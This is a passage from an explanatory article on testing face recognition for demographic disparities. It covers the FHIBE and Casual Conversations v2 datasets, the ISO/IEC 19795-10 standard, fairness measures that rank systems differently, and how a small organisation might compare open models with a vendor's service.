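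The comparison between groups set a separate threshold for each group to give a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, so it could not reveal a disparity in false matches. An organisation can measure that disparity by applying a single threshold to the same images. The analysis of causes used 15,474 genuine pairs and about 4.9 million impostor pairs matched by pronoun and similar skin colour. Each person appeared in about 5,000 impostor pairs on average, so the set supports much weaker conclusions about very low FMRs than would be expected from the total number of pairs.

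FHIBE has no children and few Europeans (4.4% of images), and it contains everyday photographs rather than selfies paired with identity cards. Meta's Casual Conversations v2 dataset has videos of 5,567 paid or otherwise consenting participants facing the camera, mostly indoors.

These poses are closer to what a selfie check receives, although Xiang and colleagues considered them a limitation. Genuine pairs taken from the same video would be unrealistically easy to match, so the set is more useful for measuring false matches.

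Neither set replaces a test on local photographs, but most organisations can't afford to build a comparable set. The images collected for FHIBE cost nearly $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000.

### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires

The international standard for demographic testing (ISO, 2024) is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to follow it must write a plan before the test begins. The plan must name the groups, the error rates and disparity measures, the size of difference that matters, and the target sample size with reasons for it. Setting these out in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results. The tester must also report how test conditions differ from real use.

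The standard covers failures to acquire and the time each check takes, as well as matching errors. If the system accepts a student only after several minutes and with the help of a lamp, her difficulty would therefore count as evidence of a disparity.

Testers should not infer someone's demographic group from the same photograph that the matcher uses. Lens distortion, for example, could affect both the inferred group and the match score, creating a false link between them. Researchers continue to develop software that infers demographic groups from photographs, and *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (2025) presents one such tool for fairness audits. A small organisation that tests volunteers can ask them which group they belong to instead.

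The standard recommends applying the same threshold to all groups, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026).

ISO leaves regulators and buyers to decide how much disparity is acceptable. Meeting the standard therefore shows that an organisation tested its system properly, not that the system is fair. The 25-page document costs 135 Swiss francs, and ISO lists it as due for revision.

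### Fairness measures that disagree

The standard also does not prescribe a single fairness score, as Öztürk and colleagues noted. Two reasonable measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose two systems have these false matches per 100,000 impostor pairs in four groups:

| | System X | System Y | Fairer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches in each group | 1, 8, 8, 8 | 2, 2, 2, 10 | |
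| Worst ÷ best | 8 | 5 | Y |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 1.68 | 3.34 | X |
| Gini coefficient | 0.21 | 0.38 | X |

System X treats one group unusually well, while system Y treats one group unusually badly. The worst-to-best ratio leaves out the two middle groups, so it can't show this difference.

The testing company Fime and academic partners studied this problem with 19 fairness measures. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* says that different measures can lead to different conclusions and that the right measure depends on the type of bias. Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (2026) similarly reports that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. A separate paper, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), proposes an index of how much the measures contradict one another.

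A small organisation can publish each group's FMR and FNMR with their margins of error, and compare the worst group's rates with limits it set in advance. It doesn't need 19 measures. In the example, both systems meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 for every group, though system Y only just does.

### When to buy a service

Buying a closed model makes the most sense when an open model, with a good detector and decent lighting, still rejects too many people at the threshold needed to keep out impostors. If InsightFace's figures for hard photographs are right, a clinic that checks 1,000 such photographs a month would falsely reject 30 to 70 fewer people with the company's closed models. If each rejection takes an employee ten minutes to resolve, that saves about 5 to 12 hours a month, which the clinic can weigh against the price. It should also consider the time those patients would save and which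 groups they come from.

A proprietary service may still have large disparities despite high benchmark scores. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that benchmark photographs are often clearer than real ones and may not represent the people on whom a system is used. Their main concern is police surveillance, where conditions are much worse than in a selfie check, but a clinic with poor cameras or an unusual population could have the same problem.

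Independent certification can help a buyer rule out weak products. The FIDO Alliance's *Bias in biometric identity systems still exists, but it is manageable* recommends it, though the alliance runs certification programmes and so has an interest in promoting them. A certificate applies to the version and conditions the laboratory tested.

Before signing a contract, the organisation should run the vendor's service and its own best open model on the same local photographs, with thresholds set so that the worst-served group has the same FMR in both. It can then compare how many genuine users each system rejects in each group. The contract should let the organisation repeat this test, share the results and receive notice before the vendor changes the model.
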